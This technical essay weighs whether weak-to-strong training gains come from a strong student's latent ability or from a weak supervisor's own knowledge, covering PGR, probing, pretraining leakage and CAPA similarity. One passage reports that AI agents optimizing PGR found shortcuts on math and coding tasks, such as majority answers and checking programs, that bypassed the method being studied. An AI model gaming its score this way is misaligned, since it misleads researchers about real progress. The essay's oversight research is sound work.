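# Whether weak-to-strong gains come from the weak supervisor's unique knowledge or the strong student's latent ability

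## Weak-to-strong training and what its gains are measured against

In weak-to-strong training, an AI model (the strong student) learns from labels produced by a less capable model (the weak supervisor). These labels, some of which are wrong, are called weak labels or pseudolabels. The student often ends up more accurate than its supervisor, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers disagree about where the extra accuracy comes from. The student may already have had the ability, the supervisor may have known things the student did not, or the student may not learn some of the supervisor's errors.

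Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman models, which they could not study directly. The usual way to make a language model behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. That works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no reviewer can reliably say whether the code is safe to run. OpenAI described people as "weak supervisors" of such systems in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), its announcement of the paper. The experiment replaces the person with a small model and the superhuman model with a large one, called the student. Both are easy to obtain, and on tasks with known answers an experimenter can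 check how much the student learned.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why this stand-in may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's students copy a small model's errors. Second, today's students' training text already contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, while superhuman knowledge may be stored in a form that is harder to elicit.

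### The experiment

The experimenter picks a task with known answers and splits the training data in half. Then:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the correct labels for the first half. (A pretrained model has so far only learned to predict text; fine-tuning is a short further round of training on one task.) This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label the second half, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student.
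3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling.

All three are then tested on the same questions, none of which appeared in their training data. Later work adopted the same steps, according to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of several replies a person will prefer. They turned each multiple-choice question in the language datasets into yes-or-no items. Each item is the question plus one candidate answer, labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, so guessing scores 50%. The weak labels on these items are soft, meaning that each is a probability, such as 0.8, rather than a 0 or 1. In chess, the label is the move that the supervisor rates most likely.

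The student never sees a ground-truth label. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, trained the supervisor on ground-truth labels and the student on weak labels. It used a further set of weak labels to decide when to stop training the student, and returned to ground-truth labels only for the final test. Any ability the student shows in that test was therefore either present before training or came through the supervisor.

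The improvement is odd because the student is trained to imitate its supervisor. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would have the same accuracy. EleutherAI points out that the effect depends on the student not fitting its labels too well. Still, the effect is robust. EleutherAI found it on 21 of 25 datasets with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, and all the models were already close to perfect on the other four.

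### The strong ceiling and the two gains

The strong ceiling is meant to show what the large model can do on the task when its labels are correct. Burns and colleagues describe it as "everything the strong model knows", but it is best read as an estimate, because fine-tuning on correct labels could fail to bring out some of the model's ability and could also teach it something new.

Call the student's accuracy before weak-to-strong training $B$ (for baseline), the supervisor's accuracy $W$, the trained student's accuracy $T$ and the strong ceiling's accuracy $C$. There are then two gains one might report:

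$$\text{gain over the supervisor} = T - W$$

$$\text{gain over the student's baseline} = T - B$$

Burns and colleagues used the gain over the supervisor and divided it by the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{T - W}{C - W}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling. When a model at about GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. On the reward-model data, students usually recovered roughly 10%.

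Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reported the other gain in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the language datasets, for a total of 180 runs. They also included a training term from Burns and colleagues that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where these contradict the weak label. The averages were as follows.

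| Model | Accuracy | Difference from the student before training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student before training ($B$) | 75.1% | |
| Weak supervisor ($W$) | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Trained student ($T$) | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Strong ceiling ($C$) | 86.3% | +11.2 |

The supervisor starts ahead of a model several times its size because it has had a full round of fine-tuning on correct labels, which the student has not yet had.

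The student gained 7.4 points over its own baseline and 3.3 points over its supervisor. PGR is 3.3 divided by 7.1, or about 46%. (That is a ratio of averages, which need not equal the average PGR of the 180 runs.) The two gains differ by exactly the supervisor's head start:

$$T - B = (T - W) + (W - B), \qquad 7.4 = 3.3 + 4.1$$

So a perfect copy of the supervisor would have achieved more than half of the gain over the baseline while scoring a PGR of 0.

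When the supervisor starts behind the student, the head start is negative and the two gains can have opposite signs. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trained students on the written-out reasoning of weaker models and used the same student after reinforcement learning as the ceiling. In one run on mathematics problems, the student scored 60.2% before training, its supervisor 32.2%, the trained student 52.0% and the ceiling 80.2%. By the PGR formula, the student recovered 41% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, but it finished 8.2 points below its own starting score. Burns and colleagues saw something similar in chess, where some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than a model of the same size with no fine-tuning.

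The table above leaves out three other weak models that Goel and colleagues tried. On some tasks, those supervisors were less accurate than the untrained student and made it worse, so the researchers dropped them from the analysis. The 7.4-point average therefore covers only pairs in which the supervisor could already teach the student something.

### What each gain can and cannot reveal

Both gains are differences between two test scores, so one can ask which test items they come from. Take the gain over the supervisor. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, which leaves

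$$T - W = (\text{supervisor wrong, student right}) - (\text{supervisor right, student wrong})$$

with each bracket standing for a share of the test items. The gain can be positive only if the first bracket is. A student can beat its supervisor only through items that the supervisor gets wrong. In the averages from Goel and colleagues the supervisor is wrong on 20.8% of items, and the student has to be right on at least 3.3 points' worth of these, or about a sixth of them.

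By contrast, a student can improve on its baseline just by learning correct answers from the supervisor. The supervisor here scored 4.1 points higher than the untrained student, so it must have been right on at least 4.1 points' worth of items that the student got wrong.

Two people can therefore disagree about "the gain" and both be right, because one means the 7.4 points and the other means the 3.3. Much of the 7.4-point gain may be the supervisor's own knowledge passing to the student, but copying the supervisor's answers would not have produced any of the 3.3-point gain.

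The supervisor's correct answers still matter for the gain over the supervisor, because they limit how many items the student gets wrong that the supervisor had right. A student that relied only on its own ability might fix some of the supervisor's mistakes but miss just as many items that the supervisor had right. When the student is right where the supervisor was wrong, we can't tell why from the score alone.

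The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The chess comparison used a zero-shot baseline, in which the pretrained model answers a prompt without any examples. Goel and colleagues instead fitted a small classifier on top of the pretrained model. Fitting the classifier takes labels, so their baseline already includes some information from labels about the task, and the gain over it should be smaller than the gain over a zero-shot baseline. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, add a comparison with the strong model fine-tuned directly on the small set of correct labels that trained the supervisor. If that model beats the weak-to-strong student, the experimenter would in practice do better to skip the supervisor.

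One weakness of PGR is that small differences in score change it a lot when the supervisor is already near the ceiling. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a student model trained only on reasoning that ended in a correct answer scored 80.8%, compared with 77.8% for the supervisor and 80.6% for the ceiling. Beating the ceiling by 0.2 points gave it a PGR of 107%.

A high PGR also doesn't show what caused it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let a team of AI agents at Anthropic search for better training methods, with PGR as the score. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. On mathematics and coding tasks, however, the agents found ways to score well that used neither the weak labels nor the strong model's abilities. They noticed that the most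 frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and they ran programs to check them.

### What a weak label carries

Three things can reach the student through a weak label, and separating them helps identify where a gain comes from. Suppose the items are film reviews and the labels are 0 and 1.

- Task information is what the labels reveal about which question is being asked. After enough labels the student can work out that 1 means the reviewer liked the film, and that the question is not whether the film is a comedy or the review well written. A supervisor that is wrong a fifth of the time can still make this clear.
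- An answer is the correct verdict on one particular review. It adds something only if the student would have got that review wrong, perhaps because it turns on a piece of slang that the supervisor knows and the student does not.
- An error is a wrong verdict. The supervisor might take a sarcastic review for praise and label it 1. If it does this with every sarcastic review, its errors follow a rule, and the student can learn that rule in the same way as it learns the task. Scattered errors have no rule to learn.

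One label can serve more than one of these purposes. A correct label on a review that the student would have classified correctly anyway gives it no new answer, but still helps specify the task.

In their list of the sources of knowledge available to each model, Goel and colleagues distinguish what the weak supervisor learned in its own pretraining from what it learned from the correct labels used to fine-tune it. The distinction matters because the strong model could have learned from the same labels directly, but it can get what the supervisor learned in pretraining only through the supervisor.

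### Three candidate explanations

In the latent-ability explanation, the student learned the skill in pretraining but does not show it until a prompt or some fine-tuning brings it out, and the weak labels do this mainly by supplying information about the task. Burns and colleagues proposed this explanation, calling it elicitation, and two theoretical papers, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), have since expressed it mathematically.

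The weak supervisor gets some things right that the strong model gets wrong even at its performance ceiling, and the student learns this complementary knowledge from the supervisor's answers. Goel and colleagues argue that this adds to the gains from elicitation, and they found larger gains on tasks where the two models made less similar mistakes.

In error filtering, the student fails to reproduce part of the supervisor's error because its representation of the data or its training cannot easily fit it. Dong and colleagues analyse a case in which some of the supervisor's errors behave like independent noise for the student, so they average out over many labels.

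## The case that the student already had the ability

Burns and colleagues expected weak-to-strong training to work because of what large models learn in pretraining. If a model can write complicated code, they argued, it should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows" instead of teaching it how to judge code. Labels with some mistakes may be good enough to elicit that knowledge.

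A model that has learned to predict the text of thousands of film reviews has probably also had to track whether the reviewer liked the film, since this affects what the reviewer writes next.

Burns and colleagues call a task salient when the model already represents it in a way that fine-tuning can easily bring out without changing the model much. They list finding an exact definition as an open problem. Salience could explain how a student beats the supervisor whose labels it imitates. At least two rules fit the weak labels fairly well: "this answer is correct" and "the supervisor would call this answer correct". The second fits better because it also accounts for the supervisor's mistakes. But if correctness is salient to the student and the pattern of those mistakes is not, a short round of training will probably teach the student the first rule before the second.

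Latent ability is hard to test for, because a model that has an ability but doesn't show it gets the same score as a model that lacks it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuning in general. Elicitation and teaching can start from the same zero-shot accuracy, and both can improve it with more data, so a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't show which one occurred. But a latent ability may take very little data to bring out, so it helps to look at what a model can do with only a handful of labels, or at its internal state.

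### Signs of latent ability in the original experiments

The simplest check for latent ability is to prompt the model without fine-tuning it. Burns and colleagues did this on seven of their language tasks, including school science, reading comprehension and everyday ethics. They compared zero-shot prompts and five-shot prompts, which include five solved examples, with fine-tuning on correct labels. Both kinds of prompt gave poor results at most model sizes, but in the largest models five-shot prompting rivalled fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five examples can't teach a model much science, so these models must have had most of the ability already.

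They then let the weak supervisor label the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, so wrong labels did some harm even to models that could do the task. But the largest students did at least as well when prompted with five weak labels as they did after plain fine-tuning on the whole set of weak labels. This counts against the view that the student learns mainly from the supervisor's individual answers, because thousands of further answers seem to have added little.

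Fine-tuning generally beat prompting once the researchers added their confidence term, and the way the term works is some evidence for latent ability. It replaces part of each weak label with the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. After a warm-up period, the training target for the largest students was one quarter weak label and three quarters the student's prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with the term than with plain fine-tuning. This pattern is what one would expect if the gain depends on how much the student can contribute.

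To look inside the student, Burns and colleagues used linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers that the network computes as it processes an input) and leaves the model itself unchanged. If a probe can read off the correct answer, the model must represent something close to it in a simple form. The averages over a set of language tasks were:

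| What the researchers did to the strong model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fitted a probe on correct labels, with no fine-tuning | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels, then fitted a probe on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on correct labels | 82% |

The plain probe's 72% accuracy means that the pretrained model does not represent these tasks in a fully linear way, at least in its last layer. Fine-tuning on weak labels raised the probe's accuracy to 78%, closing 6 of the 10 points between the plain probe and full fine-tuning, so training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier for a probe to recover. The 78% was also clearly higher than the accuracy of the students' own answers after the same training. Part of the gap between a weak-to-strong student and its ceiling is therefore ability that the student has but doesn't use in its answers.

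Burns and colleagues take the result as a sign that weak labels make a concept more salient, but it doesn't rule out other effects of the labels. Any correct answers the student learned from its supervisor would also be in its activations, and a probe can't separate them from what was there before.

The experiment on reward-model data comes closer to holding the supervisor fixed. Before the weak-to-strong step, the researchers trained the student to predict the text of all the users' requests and candidate replies, including the worst-ranked replies, without showing it the preferences. This step, which they call generative fine-tuning, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points from roughly 10%, even when they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. When they also used correct labels to choose the best point to stop training, which nobody could do in a real application, PGR reached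 30 to 40%.

The supervisor's labels were no better than before, so the improvement must have come from the student's side. It is less clear whether this was pure elicitation. The student read new text, including some replies from people or stronger models, so it may have learned something about good replies that it did not know after pretraining.

### How the gain develops during pretraining

If the ability comes from pretraining, a student with little pretraining should gain little. Yao and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using checkpoints (copies saved throughout pretraining) from two open model families. They trained each of 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as a student on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B. The tasks were reward modelling on two datasets, one about harmless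 replies and one about helpful ones. For each dataset, they set aside 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

Early checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not beat their supervisor. As pretraining went on, accuracy rose past the supervisor's level, then levelled off and fluctuated. The pattern was similar in both model families and on both datasets.

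The researchers also trained linear probes on the checkpoints using correct labels, and tested whether probe accuracy predicts how well a checkpoint performs as a student. They compared probe accuracy with evaluation loss, which measures how badly a checkpoint predicts text. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Student and dataset | $R^2$ with probe accuracy | $R^2$ with evaluation loss |
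|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmless replies | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpful replies | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmless replies | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpful replies | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is the better predictor. It was better in three of the four cases, and the two predictors did about equally well in the fourth.

The 0.90 correlation should be read cautiously for two reasons. First, the probe correlations cover only the first 50 checkpoints, which include the steep early rise, when many things about a model improve and any two of them will correlate. Second, the researchers write that they measured the students' accuracy with a linear output layer on a frozen network. If they trained only that layer, the student is itself a linear probe, fitted to weak labels instead of correct ones, and we should expect its accuracy to rise with that of the probe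 trained on correct labels.

The rise during pretraining is more solid, but it rules out less than one might hope. An early checkpoint has barely learned to represent language, so it would probably do badly on correct labels too. Someone who thinks that the supervisor passes on knowledge, or that the student filters out errors, can also accept that a student needs decent representations first. The result does count against the idea that size alone is enough, at least for these language models, since every checkpoint of a model has the same number of parameters. (In some simpler theoretical settings, gains do appear without pretraining.)

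### What the pretraining theorem assumes

Yao and colleagues back up the experiment with a theorem about a much simpler student. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and the correct label depends only on how far $x$ extends along one direction, $v_*$:

$$y = f(v_*^\top x)$$

The supervisor applies the same function $f$ but uses a somewhat wrong direction. The student has to find $v_*$ from the supervisor's labels.

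In this model, pretraining means using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. The student starts fine-tuning from that direction. If it is close enough to $v_*$, training moves the student closer still, until the supervisor's bias stops it. If the student instead starts from a random direction, and the number of labels is only proportional to $d$, it learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels.

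The theorem needs the following assumptions:

- The inputs follow a normal distribution with one dominant direction, strong enough for PCA to detect.
- This dominant direction lies close to $v_*$.
- The supervisor's bias is small enough compared with the pull towards $v_*$.
- The training steps are small.
- The function $f$ makes the task hard, in that the labels have no overall linear or quadratic trend that would give the direction away.

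Assuming that the dominant direction lies close to $v_*$ amounts to assuming that the student already has the latent ability. The theorem therefore shows what follows if pretraining has already found roughly the right concept, but not whether it has done so in language models. It also guarantees only that the student ends up within a certain distance of $v_*$, so the student must beat any supervisor that is further away. If the supervisor is also within that distance, the bound doesn't determine which of them is better.

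The simulations in the paper have a related problem. Yao and colleagues gave the supervisor an overlap of 0.5 with the correct direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Students that started with an overlap of 0.7 or 0.9 did better than the supervisor, but they were already ahead of it before training on any labels. In a more telling run, the student started behind the supervisor, at about 0.4, and still overtook it when the learning rate was right. In the longer runs, however, the students' error slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level.

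### A student that knows roughly where to look

A student can also fall between having an ability and lacking it, when pretraining has narrowed down the task but not fully identified it. Awano and Suzuki analyse this case in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. As in the theorem above, each task depends on a single direction in $d$ dimensions. The student starts with a smaller space of $s$ dimensions (a subspace) that contains this direction, but it does not start near the direction itself.

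The student generates inputs, nearly all of them from this subspace. The supervisor, a small network that has already learned the direction quite accurately, scores them. The student learns from the scores where in the subspace the direction lies.

Awano and Suzuki compare how many labelled examples different learners need. The answer depends on a whole number $p$, which is larger when the direction leaves fainter traces in the labels. Take $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 100$ and $p = 4$, and ignore constants and logarithmic factors:

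| Learner | Examples needed | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with no knowledge of the subspace | $d^{\,p-1}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| The weak supervisor, which starts inside the subspace | $d^{\,p/2}\, s^{(p-2)/2}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| The strong student, with the supervisor's scores | $s^{3/2}$ | 1,000 |

The student needs ten million times fewer examples than its supervisor did, but only part of that saving comes from latent knowledge. Before the student trains on a score $y$, the method replaces it with $y e^{y}$, which makes the direction much easier to detect. Awano and Suzuki cite an earlier result that, with a transformation of this general kind, about $d$ examples (10,000 here) are enough even for a learner with no information about the subspace. By this comparison, knowing the subspace accounts for a factor of ten. That factor also depends on the subspace being small,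 since the student needs fewer than $d$ examples only if $s$ is less than $d^{2/3}$, or about 464 in this example.

The supervisor is still important in this model. A random direction in a 100-dimensional space typically has an overlap of only about 0.1 with the correct one, so the student can hardly do the task before training. Pretraining narrowed the search from 10,000 dimensions to 100, and the supervisor's labels guide the student to the correct direction within those 100. Awano and Suzuki call this elicitation, but one could just as well say that the supervisor taught the student the task and pretraining made it a fast learner. In the terms used earlier, the labels supply a lot of task information in this case.

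The model also doesn't explain how a student beats its supervisor at the supervisor's own task, because the student's error in finding the direction can't fall below the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses the supervisor by learning the new task while keeping other abilities that the specialized supervisor never had. That advantage is real, but PGR would not measure it, because PGR compares the student and supervisor on one task.

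They illustrate the advantage with a simulation that has 1,024 dimensions, a 128-dimensional subspace and two related tasks. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the student's units for the new task had reached an overlap of about 0.95 with the correct direction, if they started with enough overlap. The units for the old task had hardly moved. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, with inputs from the whole space, had not finished learning the new task after 20 million steps, and it had already pulled the old task's units most of the way towards the new direction. The theory behind these results requires $f$ to be an even function (the same value for $z$ and $-z$), and it relies on the student generating its own inputs, which the students in the OpenAI experiments did not do.

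### The right concept with the wrong answers

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, also hold that the strong model already has the ability, but they think plain training on weak labels is a poor way to elicit it.

They treat a language model as a mixture of concepts, meaning different ways of responding to the same input. A prompt changes how much weight each concept gets. The supervisor contributes the right concept, though its answers may be wrong. One of their tasks is to make a model talk like a pirate. They told Falcon-7B, a small model, to act as a pirate and asked it who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne, but it was Paul Newman. A student should learn the style from this reply and ignore the claim about John Wayne.

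Fine-tuning on such replies doesn't separate the two. In the mathematical version, the student trains on weak labels while a second term, with weight $\eta$, pulls it back towards its original behaviour. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the student's expected squared error is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^{2}\epsilon_{\text{weak}}^{2} + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^{2}\epsilon_{\text{start}}^{2}$$

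plus a further term that is never negative. Here $\epsilon_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's bias and $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is the bias of the untrained student, which has the wrong concept. With $\eta = 0$ the student takes over the supervisor's whole bias. With a very large $\eta$ it never learns the new concept. With $\eta = 1$ it keeps at least a quarter of each squared bias. No choice of $\eta$ gets rid of both, and more data doesn't help.

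Their alternative is to have the strong model relabel the data. They put some of the supervisor's question-and-answer pairs into a prompt, ask the strong model to answer each of the remaining questions, and fine-tune it on its own answers. When the examples were written in pirate speech, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "Paul Newman" but still wrote like a pirate. In the theory, the chance that the model picks the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, but more slowly when the supervisor is worse. If the supervisor has a systematic bias, halving its overlap with the correct answer quadruples the number of examples needed.

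This result assumes that the mixture already contains the right concept, so here too the latent ability is an assumption. It also assumes that the model treats the examples in its prompt as independent draws, which Somerstep and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

In their experiments, four small models supervised GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on the pirate task, and GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Students trained directly on the weak replies learned the style, but their content scores fell well below those of the untrained model, and fell further when the supervisor was worse. Relabelling mostly avoided this loss of content. With Llama-2-7B as supervisor and GPT-4o-mini as student, relabelling scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Passing the training through an intermediate model,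 which Burns and colleagues had found helpful in chess, scored 3.8 and 8.4. A rough substitute for the confidence term scored 7.9 and 2.4, which means the student kept its facts but hardly learned the style.

The pirate task favours the latent-ability view by design, because what the supervisor teaches has nothing to do with whether an answer is true. Mathematics is a fairer test. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on correct solutions, then used them to supervise the same two students on two sets of mathematics problems. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on the weak solutions never improved it, and often made it much worse. Training on relabelled solutions did improve it, but even this brought only limited gains for GPT-4o-mini.

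Part of the disagreement with Burns and colleagues is about what counts as success. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same model without any weak supervision, and that beating the supervisor is not enough. The choice of students probably matters too. Their students, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, had already been trained extensively to answer questions, so weak supervision had less ability left to elicit and more to damage. The students in the OpenAI experiments had only been pretrained, and had to learn from the labels what they were supposed to do.

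Relabelling is good evidence for latent ability, because the student's final training answers all come from the strong model. It also raises the question of how much the supervisor's labels matter, which experiments can test directly by removing or changing them.

### Pretraining leakage

The main objection to the evidence from language tasks is that the student's pretraining data may have included the answers, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. For instance, they think it highly likely that GPT-4 was pretrained on simple science questions like those in one of their datasets. People discuss such questions, ethics and film reviews on online forums.

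If leakage explains the gain, the student already had the ability, so the latent-ability explanation would be correct for these experiments. But the student would have it because people had written the answers down, so we couldn't expect the same gain on tasks where no person knows the answer, which are the tasks researchers want weak-to-strong training for.

The objection applies most strongly to the prompting results. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, since a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has seen. The differences between tasks also fit the objection, although they don't prove it. Gains were largest on public language datasets and small on ChatGPT's proprietary preference data. In chess, the pretraining data included games by good players, but the moves they made weren't necessarily the best ones. With the smallest supervisors,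 PGR on the chess puzzles was close to zero.

To answer the objection, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks pretrained on images without any labels, using a method called DINO, and they cannot be prompted with a question. AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The researchers then fitted a linear probe on each student's activations to predict AlexNet's labels, and tested it on another 10,000 images.

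| Student | Supervisor (AlexNet) | Trained student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat their supervisor, AlexNet, by several points. This is the strongest reply to the leakage objection, because it shows that a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen the answers.

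The experiment shows that gains are possible without leakage, but it doesn't show how much of the gain on language tasks is due to leakage. The students were also far from able to do the task on their own. DINO may well have learned to place pictures of the same breed of dog close together, but it could only have learned from AlexNet which of 1,000 class numbers goes with that breed. As in Awano and Suzuki's model, the student got the structure from pretraining and the task from its supervisor.

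Error filtering could also account for some of the gain. A linear probe on a frozen network is a very limited learner, so it may have been unable to reproduce many of AlexNet's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reported only overall accuracy for this experiment, which doesn't show whether AlexNet correctly classified some images that even the DINO ceilings got wrong. If it did, the students may have learned some of those answers from it.

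## The case that the supervisor adds knowledge of its own

A model can be right about things that a more accurate model gets wrong. For example, a student might answer 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and its supervisor 70, with both right on 45, only the supervisor right on 25, and only the student right on 15. If the student keeps the 45 answers both models got right and gets 30 of the 40 questions where they differ right, it scores 75%, which is better than either model did before.

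Goel and colleagues use the same three percentages to make weak-to-strong generalization less surprising. In their view, two models usually have different strengths, and training the student on the supervisor's labels passes on some of the supervisor's strengths. They predict that a student will gain more when its mistakes overlap less with the supervisor's, because the supervisor then has more knowledge that the student lacks.

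### How CAPA measures similarity

To test the prediction, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. Raw agreement is misleading, because accurate models agree often even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two such models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them, while two that are each right half of the time agree on only 50%. The researchers' own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this expected agreement:

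$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. Suppose each model picked an option at random according to the probabilities it gives. The chance that both pick the same option, averaged over $N$ questions, is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

The other quantity, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models that are as accurate as these. Write $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ for the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and $n_x$ for the number of options in question $x$. Then

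$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{n_x - 1}$$

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. With two options there is only one way to be wrong, so the average at the end equals 1. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would. A positive value means their mistakes overlap more than that, and a negative value means they overlap less.

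If we treat every answer from the student and supervisor above as certain, the models agree on the 45 questions both get right and the 15 both get wrong, so $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.60$. The expected agreement is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$, and CAPA is $0.06 / 0.46$, or 0.13. The table keeps the two accuracies fixed and changes only the overlap.

| Overlap | Both right | Only supervisor right | Only student right | Both wrong | CAPA |
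|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student is right only where the supervisor is | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0.78 |
| The example above | 45 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated mistakes | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 0.00 |
| No shared mistakes | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | −0.52 |

As similarity between the supervisor and the student falls, the number of questions that only the supervisor gets right rises from 10 to 40. The supervisor could teach the student something on these questions.

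On two-option tasks, CAPA without probabilities is the same as error consistency, an older measure for comparing image classifiers with people. Probabilities matter in close calls, such as when one model gives an answer a 49% probability and another gives it 51%. Error consistency counts this as a full disagreement, while CAPA counts it as an agreement of about 0.5. With more than two options, CAPA also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which error consistency does not. Every task in the weak-to-strong experiment had two options, and Goel and colleagues found that the probabilities added little there.

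### Similarity and the gain over the baseline

The test used the same 180 runs as the averages given earlier. The supervisors were Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and phi-2, and the students were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 15 tasks had 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between student and supervisor (CAPA) on the validation questions before the student had seen any weak labels. They later measured the student's gain over its baseline on the test questions. Similarity predicted the gain well ($r = -0.85$), and students tended to gain more on tasks where they had started out less similar to their supervisors.

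Part of this correlation comes from how gain and similarity are calculated. The gain over the baseline includes the supervisor's head start, which also limits how similar the two models can be. In the example above, the supervisor is ten points more accurate, so the models must disagree on at least ten questions and CAPA can't exceed 0.78. Larger head starts would therefore tend to produce both lower similarity and larger gains, even if every student only copied its supervisor.

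Goel and colleagues dealt with this by calculating a partial correlation, which removes the part of each quantity that the accuracy gap between supervisor and student can predict. The correlation shrank to $r = -0.35$. By squared correlation, similarity alone accounts for 72% of the variation in gains, but for only about 12% of the variation left after controlling for the accuracy gap.

The remaining correlation was statistically significant ($p < 0.01$), but CAPA doesn't fully correct for accuracy. As *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out, the same agreement score can correspond to very different underlying error correlations when the models' accuracy differs. This makes it risky to compare CAPA between an easy task and a hard one, and the weak-to-strong correlation is mostly based on such comparisons.

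### What elicitation would also predict

Goel and colleagues note that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs on any one task. The correlation is therefore much better evidence about which tasks produce large gains than about which supervisor to choose for a given student.

It also means that the 180 runs contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. In the extreme case where each of the 15 tasks counts as a single observation, a correlation of −0.85 would still be significant, but a partial correlation of −0.35 would not be ($p$ ≈ 0.2). The real amount of evidence is somewhere between 15 and 180 observations, and for similarity it is probably nearer to 15.

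Tasks differ in many ways besides how much the supervisor knows that the student doesn't, including how easily the student's latent ability shows before training. If the small classifier used for the student's baseline can't detect an ability the student has, the baseline answers will be close to guesses.

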